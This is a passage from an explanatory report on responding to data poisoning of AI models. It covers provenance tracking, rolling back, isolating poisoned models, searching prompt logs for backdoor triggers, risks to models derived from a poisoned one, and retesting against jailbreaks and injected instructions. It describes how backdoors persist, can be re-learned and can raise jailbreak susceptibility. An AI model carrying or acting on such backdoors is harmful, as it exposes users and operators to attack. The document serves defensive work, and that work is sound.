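After finding poisoned data, a developer first needs to know where it came from and which models were trained on it. Only if they kept records can they use one poisoned example to look up its source, the date it entered the dataset, other material from the same source, and every model trained on it. Cisco, which sells AI security products, recommends tracking which models used which datasets and keeping earlier versions of each model so that the developer can restore one.

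A developer should return to the last version saved before the poison entered, which may be much older than the last version that seemed to work. In the accumulative attack on continually trained models, earlier poisoning had already prepared the weights saved just before the collapse for it. If the developer can't tell when the poison entered, they can't be sure that any saved version is clean.

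It also makes sense to isolate the poisoned model and data instead of deleting them, because the developer needs them to compare clean and poisoned models and may need them again to test models derived from the poisoned one.

A developer can use logs to check whether anyone has already used the backdoor. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to record prompts, timestamps, user accounts and the version of the model or its standing instructions. A developer who knows the trigger can then search the recorded prompts for it and find the answers it may have affected. If the poisoning made the model easier to attack without a trigger, the search also has to cover known jailbreaks and injected instructions.

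### Models built on the poisoned one

Replacing the poisoned model does not fix other models built from it. Developers fine-tune published models, merge their weights, and use them as parts of larger systems. Hintersdorf and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses part of another model, CLIP, to process its text prompts. A backdoor in that part of CLIP could affect every system that uses it.

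Further training on clean data may remove some of a poisoned model's weaknesses and leave others, so each model derived from it needs its own tests. An attacker has more to gain from a derived model that processes emails or runs commands than from the original. If the developer published the poisoned model, they also need to warn its users, because only the users know what they built from it.

A model can also inherit poison indirectly, through training data that a poisoned model labelled or selected. That data may contain the poisoned model's mistakes, so the developer should check any model trained on it, even if the two models share no weights.

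### Repeating all the tests

After cleaning, retraining or rolling back, the developer should check that the known trigger no longer works. But a cleaned model can pass this check and still relearn the backdoor from a few examples. It is better to also expose the model to new poison, search for other triggers, and try adversarial examples, membership inference and, for language models, jailbreaks and injected instructions.

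The repair can also make a model more vulnerable, which is another reason to run all the tests. Fine-tuning can make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and removing unusual training records can expose other records to privacy attacks. Adversarial training may make the next backdoor easier to plant. Rolling back to an older version restores any weaknesses the developer fixed after saving it.

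The developer should compare the repaired model with a clean one as well as with the poisoned one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak works 40% of the time on the poisoned model, 30% after repair and 20% on a matched clean model. The repair has removed only half of the added vulnerability, but it would look like a success if the developer compared only the poisoned and repaired models.

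### What official guidance covers

Official guidance mostly arranges attacks by type. NIST's (2025) taxonomy divides attacks on predictive models by whether they disrupt a service, cause wrong answers or reveal private information, and gives defences for each class separately. Its diagram correctly lists query access as what an attacker needs for a privacy attack, but a developer who saw only the diagram wouldn't learn that an attacker who also controls training data can make the same attack much stronger, for example by adding mislabelled copies of a record. NIST notes that backdoor attacks involve both the training data and the test inputs. It also warns that many defences are based on experience, not proof, and that new attacks may defeat them.

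The March 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of October 2026. In a presentation, Vassilev, one of its authors, describes the taxonomy as maintained annually and lists a future edition.

Newer guidance deals more with incident response. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, has separate playbooks for detecting poisoned training data and prompt injection. The Isle of Man's centre notes that the UK's code of practice for AI security requires plans for managing incidents and recovering from them. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* tells state agencies to find the root cause and sets a ten-business-day deadline for corrective steps, including retraining or disabling the model. A developer can add the tests for other attacks to the recovery stage of any such plan.

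### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

None of the research or guidance discussed so far documents a real incident in which someone poisoned a model and an attacker then exploited the added weakness in a second attack. The experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four prominent cases of poisoning. In the first, from 2016, users quickly changed how Microsoft's Tay chatbot behaved by talking to it. The second, from 2023, concerns manipulation of Wikipedia and LAION, a large collection of web images and captions. The third is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that placed content in Wikipedia and elsewhere, where developers may later collect it as training data. The fourth is a research study, not an incident, in which poisoned medical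 data misled a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The primer's summary of the four cases mentions no second attack on a poisoned model.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. An investigator who finds a successful jailbreak has little reason to suspect an earlier poisoning, especially if the model otherwise behaves normally. Even if they find the poison, they need a comparable clean model to tell whether the poison made the jailbreak easier. Few organisations will have one unless they kept the data and settings needed to train it.
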